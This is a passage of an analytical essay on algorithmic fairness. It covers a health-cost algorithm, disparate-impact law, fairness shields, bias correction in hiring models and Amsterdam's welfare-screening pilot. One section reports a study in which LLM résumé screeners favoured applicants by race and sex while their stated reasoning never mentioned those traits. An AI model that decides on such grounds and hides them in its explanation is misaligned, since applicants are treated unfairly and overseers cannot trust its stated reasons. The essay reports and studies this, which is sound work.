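An audit of the software's own predictions would have missed this, because it predicted medical costs about equally well for both races. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. The researchers point to barriers to care, such as transport and work, and to problems between Black patients and the health system, including mistrust and doctors' perceptions. Since the hospital spent less on equally sick Black patients, an accurate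 forecast of cost underestimated their illness.

More data would only have made the cost forecast more accurate. The researchers instead trained three new versions on the same kind of data, each predicting a different outcome, and compared the patients above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black share of patients selected | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
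|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share. A larger and more famous figure from the study, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which software can only predict, and it never exchanged two patients of the same race. The figure measures how uneven the original selection was, not what a better target would achieve. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) mistakenly presents it as the effect of replacing cost with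 a closer measure of need.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

The hospital's doctors had corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the program. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

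Software can help to choose a target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a tool called AEquity on the same problem, using a sample of 1,024 patients, and reports that it can identify which of the three targets produces the least bias, even from a small sample. This is useful evidence that software can also help diagnose a cause. But people had already proposed the targets that the tool compared, and someone had to decide that the program should serve the sickest patients. The manufacturer had a reason to choose cost, because one purpose of the program was to save money. Ragnedda and Ruiu conclude that auditors should ask who chose the target, because an audit that begins after that choice may certify an unequal policy.

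### How courts decide whether a disparity is justified

Knowing what caused a disparity is not enough to show that the disparity is wrong. Courts in the United States and the European Union allow some disparities and use similar tests to decide which ones.

The American doctrine of disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the Supreme Court held there that employment practices disproportionately excluding minority candidates are illegal whatever the employer intended. Congress later wrote the doctrine into law, including the tests of business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives.

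Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a job that requires employees to lift 100 pounds. More women than men may fail this requirement, so the employer has to justify it. A court would need to know how often employees lift that weight and what happens if they can't. If the employer could buy a hoist, the court would also have to consider whether the hoist would work as well and how much it would cost.

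It can be hard to decide whether an alternative works as well, and the health software is an example. When it predicted illness instead of cost, the patients it selected accounted for more of the chronic conditions but less of the spending. Which version works better depends on whether the program was meant to help sick people or find expensive patients, so a judge would have to settle that before comparing them.

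EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. To be justified, the rule must have a legitimate aim, help to achieve it, and go no further than necessary. Once a claimant has established the disadvantage, the employer must show that the rule meets all three conditions, including necessity. In the United States, by contrast, the claimant has to identify the better alternative.

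The German state of Hesse gave priority for legal training to applicants who had completed compulsory military or civilian service. Only men had to serve, so the rule disadvantaged women. In *Schnorbus* (2000), the European Court of Justice nevertheless allowed it because it merely offset the delay that service had caused. The disparity and its cause were both beyond dispute, but the court still had to weigh the reason for the rule.

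### Why European tests resist automation

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that software cannot apply these European tests because judges decide too much according to context. Judges choose the disadvantaged group, the people to compare it with, the relevant date and the evidence they will accept. They also decide how serious a disadvantage has to be, which can depend on the harm, the group's history and the country. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality".

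Many discrimination cases involve no statistics. A claimant can instead rely on common sense, circumstantial evidence or, more controversially, a test with matched applicants. In *Schnorbus*, the court recognized without figures that a preference for people who had done compulsory service would favor men. Legal scholars have been reluctant to require statistics because they could favor whichever side can afford better experts, and because figures on disability, sexual orientation and ethnicity often do not exist.

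When claimants offer statistics, judges decide which population the statistics must cover. The European Court of Justice rejected figures showing that women did most of the part-time work in Berlin, because the disputed rule applied throughout Germany. A German court accepted figures for Bavaria because the rule in that case covered only Bavarian civil servants.

Those two decisions support the argument less than they may seem to, because both fit a simple rule that software could follow, namely that the statistics should cover the same area as the disputed policy. Other decisions are inconsistent. In *Seymour-Smith*, the European Court of Justice said that the best approach was to compare the proportions of men and women who could and could not meet a requirement. In *Gerster*, it looked only at the disadvantaged group, although it had figures for the other. Such inconsistency might be a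 reason to standardize the test.

The argument is stronger for questions of value, such as how much disadvantage an employer may impose to save a given amount of money, or whether a group's history should lower the threshold. No dataset contains the answers. A developer could program them, but Wachter and colleagues object that this would transfer the decision from judges to companies and make it rigid. A legislature could set fixed thresholds instead, so their case against automation depends partly on EU law staying as it is.

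They also accept that an open-ended law lets companies pick a measure that makes them look fair, so they recommend that courts use a standard set of statistics as evidence but remain free to interpret it.

### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues propose a statistic called conditional demographic disparity. Demographic disparity is a group's share of the people rejected minus its share of the people accepted. If women make up 57% of the rejected applicants and 37% of the accepted ones, the disparity is 20 percentage points. The conditional version makes this comparison separately among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as the job they applied for.

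Suppose an employer recruits for engineering and customer support:

| | Women accepted | Men accepted | Women's share of accepted | Women's share of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 100 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 20% | 20% |
| Support | 160 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 80% | 80% |
| Both | 260 of 1,000 | 440 of 1,000 | 37% | 57% |

Overall, the employer accepts 26% of women and 44% of men. Within each job, it accepts women and men at the same rate, so the conditional disparity is zero. The overall gap arises because most women applied for support jobs, which were harder to get.

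Whether that excuses the employer depends on why women applied for those jobs. If they preferred support work and knew the odds, comparing applicants within each job makes sense. If recruiters had steered female engineers toward support, the comparison would hide the discrimination by treating its result as neutral. The numbers would be the same in both cases. In a lawsuit, the employer has an incentive to propose a variable that makes the gap disappear, and the claimant to oppose it.

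Reducing the result to one number can also hide disparities. A common method averages the disparities across jobs, giving more weight to jobs with more applicants. In the earlier example of warehouse and finance jobs, group B's disparity is 20.8 points in the warehouse and −20.8 points in finance, and the average is zero even though the disparity in each job is large. A court would need to see the figure for each job as well as the average.

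Neither problem refutes Wachter and colleagues, who offer the statistic only as evidence for a judge. The statistic gives both sides a common starting point, and it includes the people who benefited as well as those who lost out, as the court recommended in *Seymour-Smith*. But a detector can't use it to show that a disparity is justified unless someone has already decided which differences between people count.

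### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein are more optimistic in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect and prove than when people decide, provided that the law requires companies to keep the right records. A manager may conceal or not know the reason for a rejection, whereas an algorithm's developers have to specify what it predicts and which data it learns from, and a court can examine both. An expert can also rerun the algorithm with one fact changed.

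The health study, which Mullainathan also co-wrote, is good evidence for this view. The researchers found the target that caused the disparity, replaced it and measured the improvement. They could not have retrained the hospital's doctors on a different target and compared the results. Narayanan (2025) agrees in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that bias is easier to measure in a centralized automated system than in many scattered human decisions.

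These advantages depend on access, and Obermeyer and colleagues stress how unusual it was to have a commercial algorithm's inputs, outputs and target. Wachter and colleagues describe two employment cases, *Kelly* and *Meister*, in which the European Court of Justice held that the organization did not have to give the claimant other people's data. A rejected applicant may also have no reason to suspect discrimination, since software gives none of the signals that a prejudiced interviewer might.

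Both sides want better records and more statistical evidence. Courts already use statistics, especially in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the European Court of Justice has recognized that they can help refute a claim as well as support one. Wachter and colleagues think statistics may have to become the default evidence against automated systems, because discrimination may be visible only in large numbers of decisions. The optimistic case therefore weakens the claim that a disparity's cause must remain hidden, but it does less to show that software could decide whether the disparity is justified.

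### US policy after Executive Order 14281

The federal government has changed its position on whether an unintended disparity can be unlawful. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to *Trump’s Executive Order*, a critical account by the civil rights coalition The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. It also revoked presidential approval of disparate-impact regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programs that receive federal money.

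Four federal departments have since removed disparate-impact liability from their Title VI regulations. The Justice Department did so on December 10, 2025 (Department of Justice, 2025), and the Transportation and Labor Departments in June and July 2026 (HR Law Watch, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, 2026). The health department followed on July 24, with immediate effect (LeadingAge, *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*).

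Federal agencies are also moving away from disparate-impact enforcement in housing and lending. In February 2026, the housing department proposed to drop its disparate-impact rule and leave the question to the courts, according to Wipfli's *Changing disparate impact enforcement creates new compliance challenges for lenders*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has issued a final rule ending federal oversight of disparate impact in lending. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* reports that lenders will face claims only where emails or other evidence show intentional bias.

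The main change for employment is the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the federal hiring guidelines. According to the opinion, a disparity may be evidence of intentional discrimination but cannot be a violation in itself.

Even after the opinion, Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, still provides for disparate-impact claims. Private plaintiffs can continue to bring them unless the courts decide otherwise, according to HR Law Watch. State laws also remain in force, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules for lenders. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* advises employers to keep documenting the business necessity of their tests. But the opinion may make some employers hesitate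 to keep testing for disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

How a regulator would treat the health software's disparity depends on the legal standard. The software did not use race, its manufacturer had a plausible reason to predict cost, and the researchers described the bias as inadvertent, so a regulator concerned only with intent would probably have no case. A regulator concerned with effects would ask the manufacturer or the hospital to justify the same measured disparity.

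### Whether fairness is too narrow a question

Narayanan adds that a system might be unacceptable even if it has no disparity. He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found equal error rates in COMPAS. Courts would still be using the score to help decide whether to jail people for crimes they had not committed, and equal error rates would not satisfy people who object to that practice.

Narayanan makes a similar criticism of hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent test of whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested one video interview tool, adding a bookshelf to the background of the same video raised its score substantially. A tool that scores people almost at random could pass an audit of selection rates and still waste applicants' and employers' time. Narayanan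 also considers it demeaning to make people perform for a machine. He notes that employers use these tools mostly for lower-paid jobs, a pattern that an audit of one system would not detect.

In other cases, the main problem is that people have no way to challenge a decision. Dutch authorities used a system to accuse people of welfare fraud, often based on flawed data and without a chance to appeal. The resulting scandal led the government to resign in 2021. Equalizing the rate of false accusations across groups would not have given the accused a way to appeal.

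Narayanan accepts fairness measures as diagnostic signs that something may be wrong, but objects to treating them as constraints that a system only has to satisfy. He also credits the campaign for algorithmic fairness with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to abandon a gender-biased résumé screener. It is uncertain whether audits delay deeper reforms, and he acknowledges that this is hard to test.

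Narayanan's last example is a disparity with a fairly clear cause but no agreed remedy. In 2016, Amazon chose where to offer free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in an eligible neighborhood, probably because segregation and unequal incomes had shaped where profitable customers lived. Narayanan considers the result unjust, but he asks how much of that history one company should have to repair, and who should decide. He thinks the public should decide through democratic politics, since people will fiercely resist even a brilliant philosophical argument if they reject its conclusion.

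This is a good reason not to leave the decision to engineers or a single reviewer, but it is less reassuring for a minority that loses the vote. Discrimination law exists partly because majorities have often accepted disparities that disadvantage other people.

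## What happens when correction is automated

The fourth premise of the argument for human judgment is that every correction shifts burdens from some people to others. A critic could accept this and still want software to make the corrections, because some automated methods come with a mathematical proof that the result will stay within a set limit, and no human reviewer can offer such a proof.

### Changing the data, the training or the cutoff

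Most correction methods change a system before it goes into use. As Cano Córdoba (2025) explains in *Towards Responsible AI*, developers can change the training data, the training goal, or the rule that turns scores into decisions.

Reweighting changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose a benefits agency trains its software on 1,000 past investigations. Investigators found errors in 240 of 600 claims from group 1 (40%) and in 240 of 400 claims from group 2 (60%).

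1. The agency calculates the overall error rate, which is 48%.
2. It works out how many claims with errors each group would have at that rate: 288 in group 1 and 192 in group 2.
3. It divides these numbers by the actual ones. Each claim with an error now counts as 1.2 claims in group 1 and as 0.8 in group 2.
4. It does the same for claims without errors, which count as 0.87 in group 1 and 1.3 in group 2, and trains the software on the weighted claims.

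Both groups now have a weighted error rate of 48%, so the software will probably flag fewer people in group 2 and more in group 1. That is an improvement if past investigators were too hard on group 2, but if people in group 2 really made more errors, the software will learn something false from the weights.

A fairness constraint changes the goal of training. Ordinary training adjusts a model's settings to reduce its errors, and a developer can add a penalty for unequal treatment:

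total to minimize = error rate + λ × gap between groups

1. The developer chooses a fairness measure and a value for λ, the weight of the penalty.
2. The training program makes predictions and calculates the total.
3. It adjusts the settings to reduce the total, and repeats this many times.
4. If the gap is still too wide, the developer raises λ and trains the model again.

Suppose one version of a model has an error rate of 10% and a gap of 12 points, and another has an error rate of 11% and a gap of 4 points. If λ is 0.1, adding λ times the gap to the error rate gives totals of 11.2 and 11.4, so training favors the more accurate version. If λ is 0.2, the totals are 12.4 and 11.8, so training favors the more equal one. The developer who sets λ therefore decides how many extra errors to accept for a smaller gap. The constraint applies only to the training data, and pymetrics' models showed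 adverse impact in some positions even though the company had constrained them during development.

Group-specific thresholds leave the model alone and change the cutoff for each group.

1. The developer collects past scores for each group.
2. For every possible cutoff, the developer calculates the chosen rate, such as the selection rate.
3. The developer picks one cutoff per group so that the rates match.
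4. The system applies each group's cutoff to new applicants.

In the hiring example, the employer could equalize selection rates by lowering group B's cutoff, which would add 150 recommendations, or by raising group A's, which would remove 150. US law mostly prohibits both changes in hiring, because the Civil Rights Act's ban on adjusting test scores also covers separate cutoffs by race or sex.

### Fairness shields

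These methods aim for equal rates over the long run, so a system can still treat two groups very differently in a particular month. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to correct decisions while a system is running. A fairness shield is a program that receives each recommendation, the applicant's group and the penalty for overriding the recommendation, then makes the final decision. It doesn't receive the applicant's skills or experience, which the original software has already considered.

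The shield has a horizon, which is the number of decisions after which the gap between groups must be within a bound. Its developer calculates the cheapest policy in advance by working backward from the horizon:

1. At the horizon, a gap within the bound has a cost of 0 and a wider gap has an infinite cost.
2. One decision earlier, the program compares two options for each possible applicant. Keeping the recommendation costs nothing now, and overriding it costs c. The program adds the expected cost of whatever would follow.
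3. It selects the cheaper option, averages the results over the applicants who might come next, and moves back another decision.

In symbols, where V is the expected cost from that point on:

V(now) = average over next applicants of min[V(after keeping), c + V(after overriding)]

Suppose four applicants arrive in the order A, B, A, B. A real shield does not have the order in advance, but fixing it here simplifies the arithmetic. The software recommends accepting 80% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B. Each override carries a penalty of 1, and the final selection rates may differ by at most 50 percentage points. With two applicants per group, the system breaks this bound only if it accepts both applicants from one group and neither from the other.

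The system has accepted the first applicant and rejected the second, and the software now recommends the third, who is from group A.

| Decision on the third applicant | Cost now | Expected cost of the last decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, as recommended | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reject | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the shield accepts the third applicant, it must also accept the fourth. The software has a 60% chance of rejecting that person, which would force an override, so the expected number of overrides is 0.6. Since this is less than 1, the shield keeps the recommendation and waits.

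Without the shield, about 24% of such sequences would break the bound. The shield prevents every violation with a single override, always of the decision on the last applicant, whose result then depends on decisions about three other people. But if the third applicant were a borderline case whose override cost only 0.5, the shield would reject that person immediately. It would then meet the same bound by taking a place from group A instead of perhaps adding one for group B.

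Over a single horizon, the gap is guaranteed to end within the bound in every sequence, even if the developer has misjudged which applicants are likely to come. A bad estimate only makes the overrides more disruptive than necessary. Cano and colleagues tested shields on standard datasets about income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing. The models never broke the bounds with shields, but without them they broke the bound on selection rates in 44% of cases and the bound on true positive rates in 65%.

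When the shields had to keep selection rates within 10 points of each other, accuracy fell by less than 9% on every dataset. It fell much more when they had to keep true positive rates within 10 points, dropping by more than 50% on the German credit data. Calculating true positive rates also requires knowing the true outcomes, even for rejected applicants. Cano Córdoba adds that accuracy was measured against the datasets' labels, which may be biased.

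A strict bound can force strange decisions. Suppose the horizon is 100 applicants, the bound is less than one percentage point, and the first 99 applicants belong to group A while the last belongs to group B. Group B's selection rate will be either 0% or 100%, so the shield can meet the bound only if it has accepted all 99 members of group A or rejected them all. Cano and colleagues expect such lopsided sequences to be rare in practice. However, part of the reason a shield can always keep its guarantee is that rejecting everyone would satisfy it.

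Repeating a shield every quarter can still leave a large gap over a longer period. Suppose one member of group A and 99 members of group B apply in the first quarter, and the system rejects them all. In the next quarter, 99 members of group A and one member of group B apply, and it accepts them all. The gap in acceptance rates is zero in each quarter, but over the six months the system has accepted 99% of group A and 1% of group B.

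A shield can avoid this by recalculating its policy each period to account for past decisions. In the tests, recalculated shields always met the bound, while shields reused without recalculation met it in about 96% of runs for selection rates. The guarantee for recalculated shields requires enough applicants from both groups. If there are too few, according to Cano Córdoba, the shield stops intervening until the next period. Small groups, whose disparities are also the hardest to detect, can therefore lose this protection. The shields also assume that today's decisions do not affect who applies later.

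Before a shield can run, a person has to supply several inputs:

| Input | Value in the example | Effect of a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | A and B | The shield ignores gaps between all other groups |
| Fairness measure | Selection rates | True positive rates would count only suitable applicants |
| Bound | 50 points | A tighter bound requires more overrides |
| Horizon | Four decisions | A longer horizon lets later decisions offset earlier ones |
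| Cost of an override | 1 for everyone | Lower costs for borderline applicants make them likelier to be overridden |

The developer also has to estimate how often each kind of applicant and recommendation will occur, but software can do this from past data.

### Energy shields

A fairness shield of this kind may do nothing for a long time and then take complete control as the gap approaches the bound. In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) replace this abrupt change with random overrides that become more likely as the imbalance grows.

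Suppose two companies should each receive half of the advertising slots on a website. When the next ad would widen the imbalance, the shield might override it with probability 4 × (share − 0.5)², where share is company A's fraction of the slots so far. If company A has had 60% of the slots, the shield has a 4% chance of overriding its next ad. At 80%, the chance is 36%.

The strength of these nudges determines where the share settles. If the software would give company A 65% of the slots, keeping its share at 50% means overriding 15% of all decisions indefinitely, or 23% of the decisions in company A's favor. The formula above would not hold the share at 50%, because its nudges disappear there and the share would drift up again. The developer has to choose a formula whose nudges disappear somewhere below 50%.

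An energy shield guarantees that, after an initial burn-in period, the running rate stays within a tolerated range with high probability. It also guarantees that the running rate converges on a target in the long run, provided that the underlying software keeps recommending at a constant rate. If the software's rate changes unpredictably, no useful shield can guarantee convergence, but a strong enough nudge can still keep the running rate within a range.

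Cano and colleagues compared energy shields with the earlier designs on sequences of 500 people:

| Shield | Average final gap in selection rates | Average number of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.6 points | 25 |
| Repeated each period | 3.6 points | 24 |
| Recalculated each period | 7.2 points | 6 |

The researchers had set the energy shields to keep the long-run gap to at most 7.5 points, and the others to at most 15. So the recalculated shields met their limit with about a quarter as many overrides as the energy shields. The energy shields achieved a smaller gap by changing the results of about 19 more people in every 500.

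With random overrides, two identical applicants can also receive different decisions. Cano and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the burn-in is partly a value judgment. In their example, a college waits two years before evaluating its shield, so students who apply during those years have no guarantee of fairness.

### Removing race and sex from a model's calculations

Shields change decisions a model has already made, but developers can also try to stop the model from using race or sex at all. The easiest way is to tell it not to. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions on language models that screened résumés. In simple prompts, the instructions kept racial gaps in interview rates to 2 percentage points or less.

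The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, even though the instructions were the same. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11. All the gaps favored Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

The effect was hard to predict. When given Meta's company description, three commercial models, since superseded, showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before deciding removed the gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gaps back. Meta's language about diversity did not seem to be the cause, because similar gaps remained after the researchers deleted it. The models' stated reasoning did not help identify the bias. In one test, changing the applicant's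 race or sex reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned either characteristic.

Karvonen and Marks had more success with editing the models' activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For race, the method has four steps:

1. Run the model on sample texts about Black people and about White people, and average the activations for each set.
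2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result. This gives a direction along which the model's activations differ by race.
3. Find the midpoint between the two averages along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real application, move its activations to the midpoint along that direction and leave everything else unchanged.

new activation = old activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

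If texts about Black people average 1 on this scale and texts about White people average 3, the edit moves every application to 2. The researchers repeated the procedure for sex and applied both edits throughout the model.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was an applicant's membership in a college alumni group, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts. The models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

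This is the best evidence for automatic correction, because the edit removes an irrelevant influence instead of overriding decisions until the totals match. Some applicants still lose interviews because their race or sex no longer helps them, but they have little claim to that advantage. The fourth premise is still true here, but it gives little reason to involve a person in each correction once an employer has decided that race and sex should not count.

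The evidence is narrower than that conclusion might suggest. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two sexes, and their prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. They edited open models, but an employer using a commercial model would need the vendor to make the edit. They also cite an earlier attempt by other researchers that only halved the bias and worked poorly when the prompt format changed.

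### The AI Bias Firewall

A system can ignore sex and still select men and women at very different rates. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, measured the effect of correcting for sex, race and age with a tool called the AI Bias Firewall. The tool scores each applicant twice. For the second score, it changes the applicant's sex, race and age group to the groups that do better in the data. It flags the decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

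Barach tested the tool on Adult, a dataset of US census records, treating an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for advancing in a hiring process. A simple model trained on these records advanced women at 0.078 times the rate of men. Reversing every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for sex to 0.449 and the ratio for race from 0.386 to 0.582, but both were still well below 0.8.

The correction fell short because the model also used education, working hours and type of employer, which carry information about sex and race. Barach calls this proxy leakage. The target, high income, was also unequal in the data. It applied to 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women, a ratio of 0.36, so even a perfect predictor would fail the four-fifths rule. To correct the model further, an employer would have to decide whether working hours are a fair qualification or reflect, for example, an unequal division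 of childcare.

Most of the corrections turned advances into rejections. For every 1,000 applicants, the model advanced 128 and the tool flagged 80 decisions. Correcting all 80 would reject 71 people the model had advanced and advance nine it had rejected, leaving 66 people advancing, about half as many as before. The figures imply that women's advancement rate would rise from about 1.4% to 3.6%, while men's would fall from about 18% to 8%. An employer with a fixed number of interviews could fill the empty places, but would need another rule to decide who gets them.

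Barach reports a detection score of 0.963 for the tool, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But Barach counts a decision as biased if it changes when the tool resets sex, race and age, and the tool ranks decisions by how far the same reset moves their scores. The result mainly shows that large changes in these scores are more likely to cross the cutoff, not that the tool finds the decisions a court or an independent reviewer would call biased.

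The tool is meant to help people choose which cases to review, and Barach does not recommend automatic correction. People who reviewed the 1% of decisions with the largest changes would find half of the wrongful rejections, by the tool's definition.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to correct a system that would affect real welfare applicants. The city's caseworkers read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements and visit people's homes. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later obtained the model and its test results, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project's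 history.

Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". It learned from 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features such as assets and previous benefits. The city left out sex, nationality and age. It admitted that this label depended on subjective interpretation, so the model could have learned caseworkers' prejudices along with their expertise. More than half of the training cases had the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

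Lighthouse Reports compared the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

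Flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, but non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the other measures. Two of these, the false positive share and the false positive rate, are easy to confuse, and Lighthouse Reports sometimes uses one name for the other. Both count wrongly flagged people, but the share divides by all applicants in the group, while the rate divides by only those who didn't need investigation. Non-Dutch applicants fared 29% worse on the share and 70% worse on the rate. The gap is wider on the rate because, according to the labels, about 60% of non-Dutch applications needed investigation, compared with 47% of Dutch ones.

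The city chose to equalize the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also easier to calculate, since the city has to check only the people it flags. The false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the others had sound applications. But even when the shares are equal, honest people in one group can face a higher risk than those in the other. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, an honest non-Dutch applicant would have faced a 37% risk of being flagged, and an honest Dutch applicant a 28% risk.

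The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by nationality. It gave investigation-worthy cases less weight if the person had a non-Western nationality and more weight if the person had a Western one, and it did the reverse for other cases. Afterward, the false positive shares of the two groups were almost equal, but the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were mistaken grew substantially. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than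 other people, and this gap, which the city had not tested for, also widened.

The results encouraged the city to go ahead. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and promised that an employee would check each flag before a full investigation. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, had already asked the city to abandon the project. It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

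In the mid-2023 pilot, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 live applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The project manager wanted another year to improve it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The Pulitzer Center reports that the project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

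The evidence does not establish that reweighting overcorrected the model. The reversal appears in a comparison of the original model on applications from 2021 and 2022 with the reweighted model on applications from 2023, so the applicants changed as well as the model. Investigators may have differed in how they applied the subjective label, and with so few applications, chance could explain part of the gaps. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cutoff was too low, which would explain the extra flags but would not easily explain their distribution.

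The gap between men and women also reversed, although the city had not reweighted by sex. Reweighting by nationality might have affected that gap indirectly, but something else may have caused both reversals. A fairer test would run both versions of the model on the same applications and keep investigators from knowing which version had flagged each one.

Unequal treatment continued after Amsterdam stopped the pilot, because the city returned to the caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that returning to them was also a choice. The city had measured the caseworkers' bias only because it was planning to replace them, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the subject.

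### Leveling down

A correction can also produce equality by treating some people worse without helping anyone. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell criticize this practice, known as leveling down, in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023).

Suppose a hospital's software detects 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B. The hospital could close the gap by ignoring some warnings for group A until it detected only 70% of that group's cancers. For every 100 patients with cancer in group A, doctors would miss another 20, and patients in group B would be no better off.

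Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell blame the way researchers measure fairness. A measure that only compares groups gives a perfect score whether the hospital detects 90% of cancers in both groups or 70%, so a program that minimizes the gap can produce either outcome. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default". In their view, it contradicts the usual purpose of fairness research, which is to improve the lives of disadvantaged groups. They also find that researchers do not currently measure or report the information needed to justify leveling down.

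Shields and constrained training partly protect against this, because penalties for overrides and errors discourage needless losses. How well they protect depends on the penalties the developer sets. If every override carries the same penalty, withdrawing a cancer warning is treated as no worse than issuing an unnecessary one.

Taking something away is sometimes unavoidable, as when an employer has a fixed number of interviews to offer. But in the hospital, diagnosing one patient early does not usually prevent another from being diagnosed early.

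*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* proposes starting from the harm people suffer instead of the gap between groups. Under this approach, the hospital would look for ways to detect more cancers in group B, such as a second scan or a lower threshold for warnings. A lower threshold would also send more healthy people for biopsies, and software could estimate how many for each additional cancer found. Whether that number is acceptable depends on how dangerous the cancer is and how much patients mind the biopsy, so the hospital would need to ask its doctors and the patients in group B.

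## Whether an AI system could make the judgment instead

Someone has to choose a fairness measure, judge whether a disparity is justified and decide who bears the burden of correcting it, but that may not have to be a human. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2020 that software could not apply Europe's discrimination tests because they depend so much on context, but today's language models can read a case file, compare it with past rulings and give reasons. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. He still finds areas where it falls well behind people, but no longer attributes these gaps to simple errors. A company could therefore accept that disparities need interpretation and still assign that work to a model.

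People who object to this may have any of three arguments in mind:

- Capability: models judge such cases worse than people do.
- Independence: a model may share the faults of the system it checks, and so miss them.
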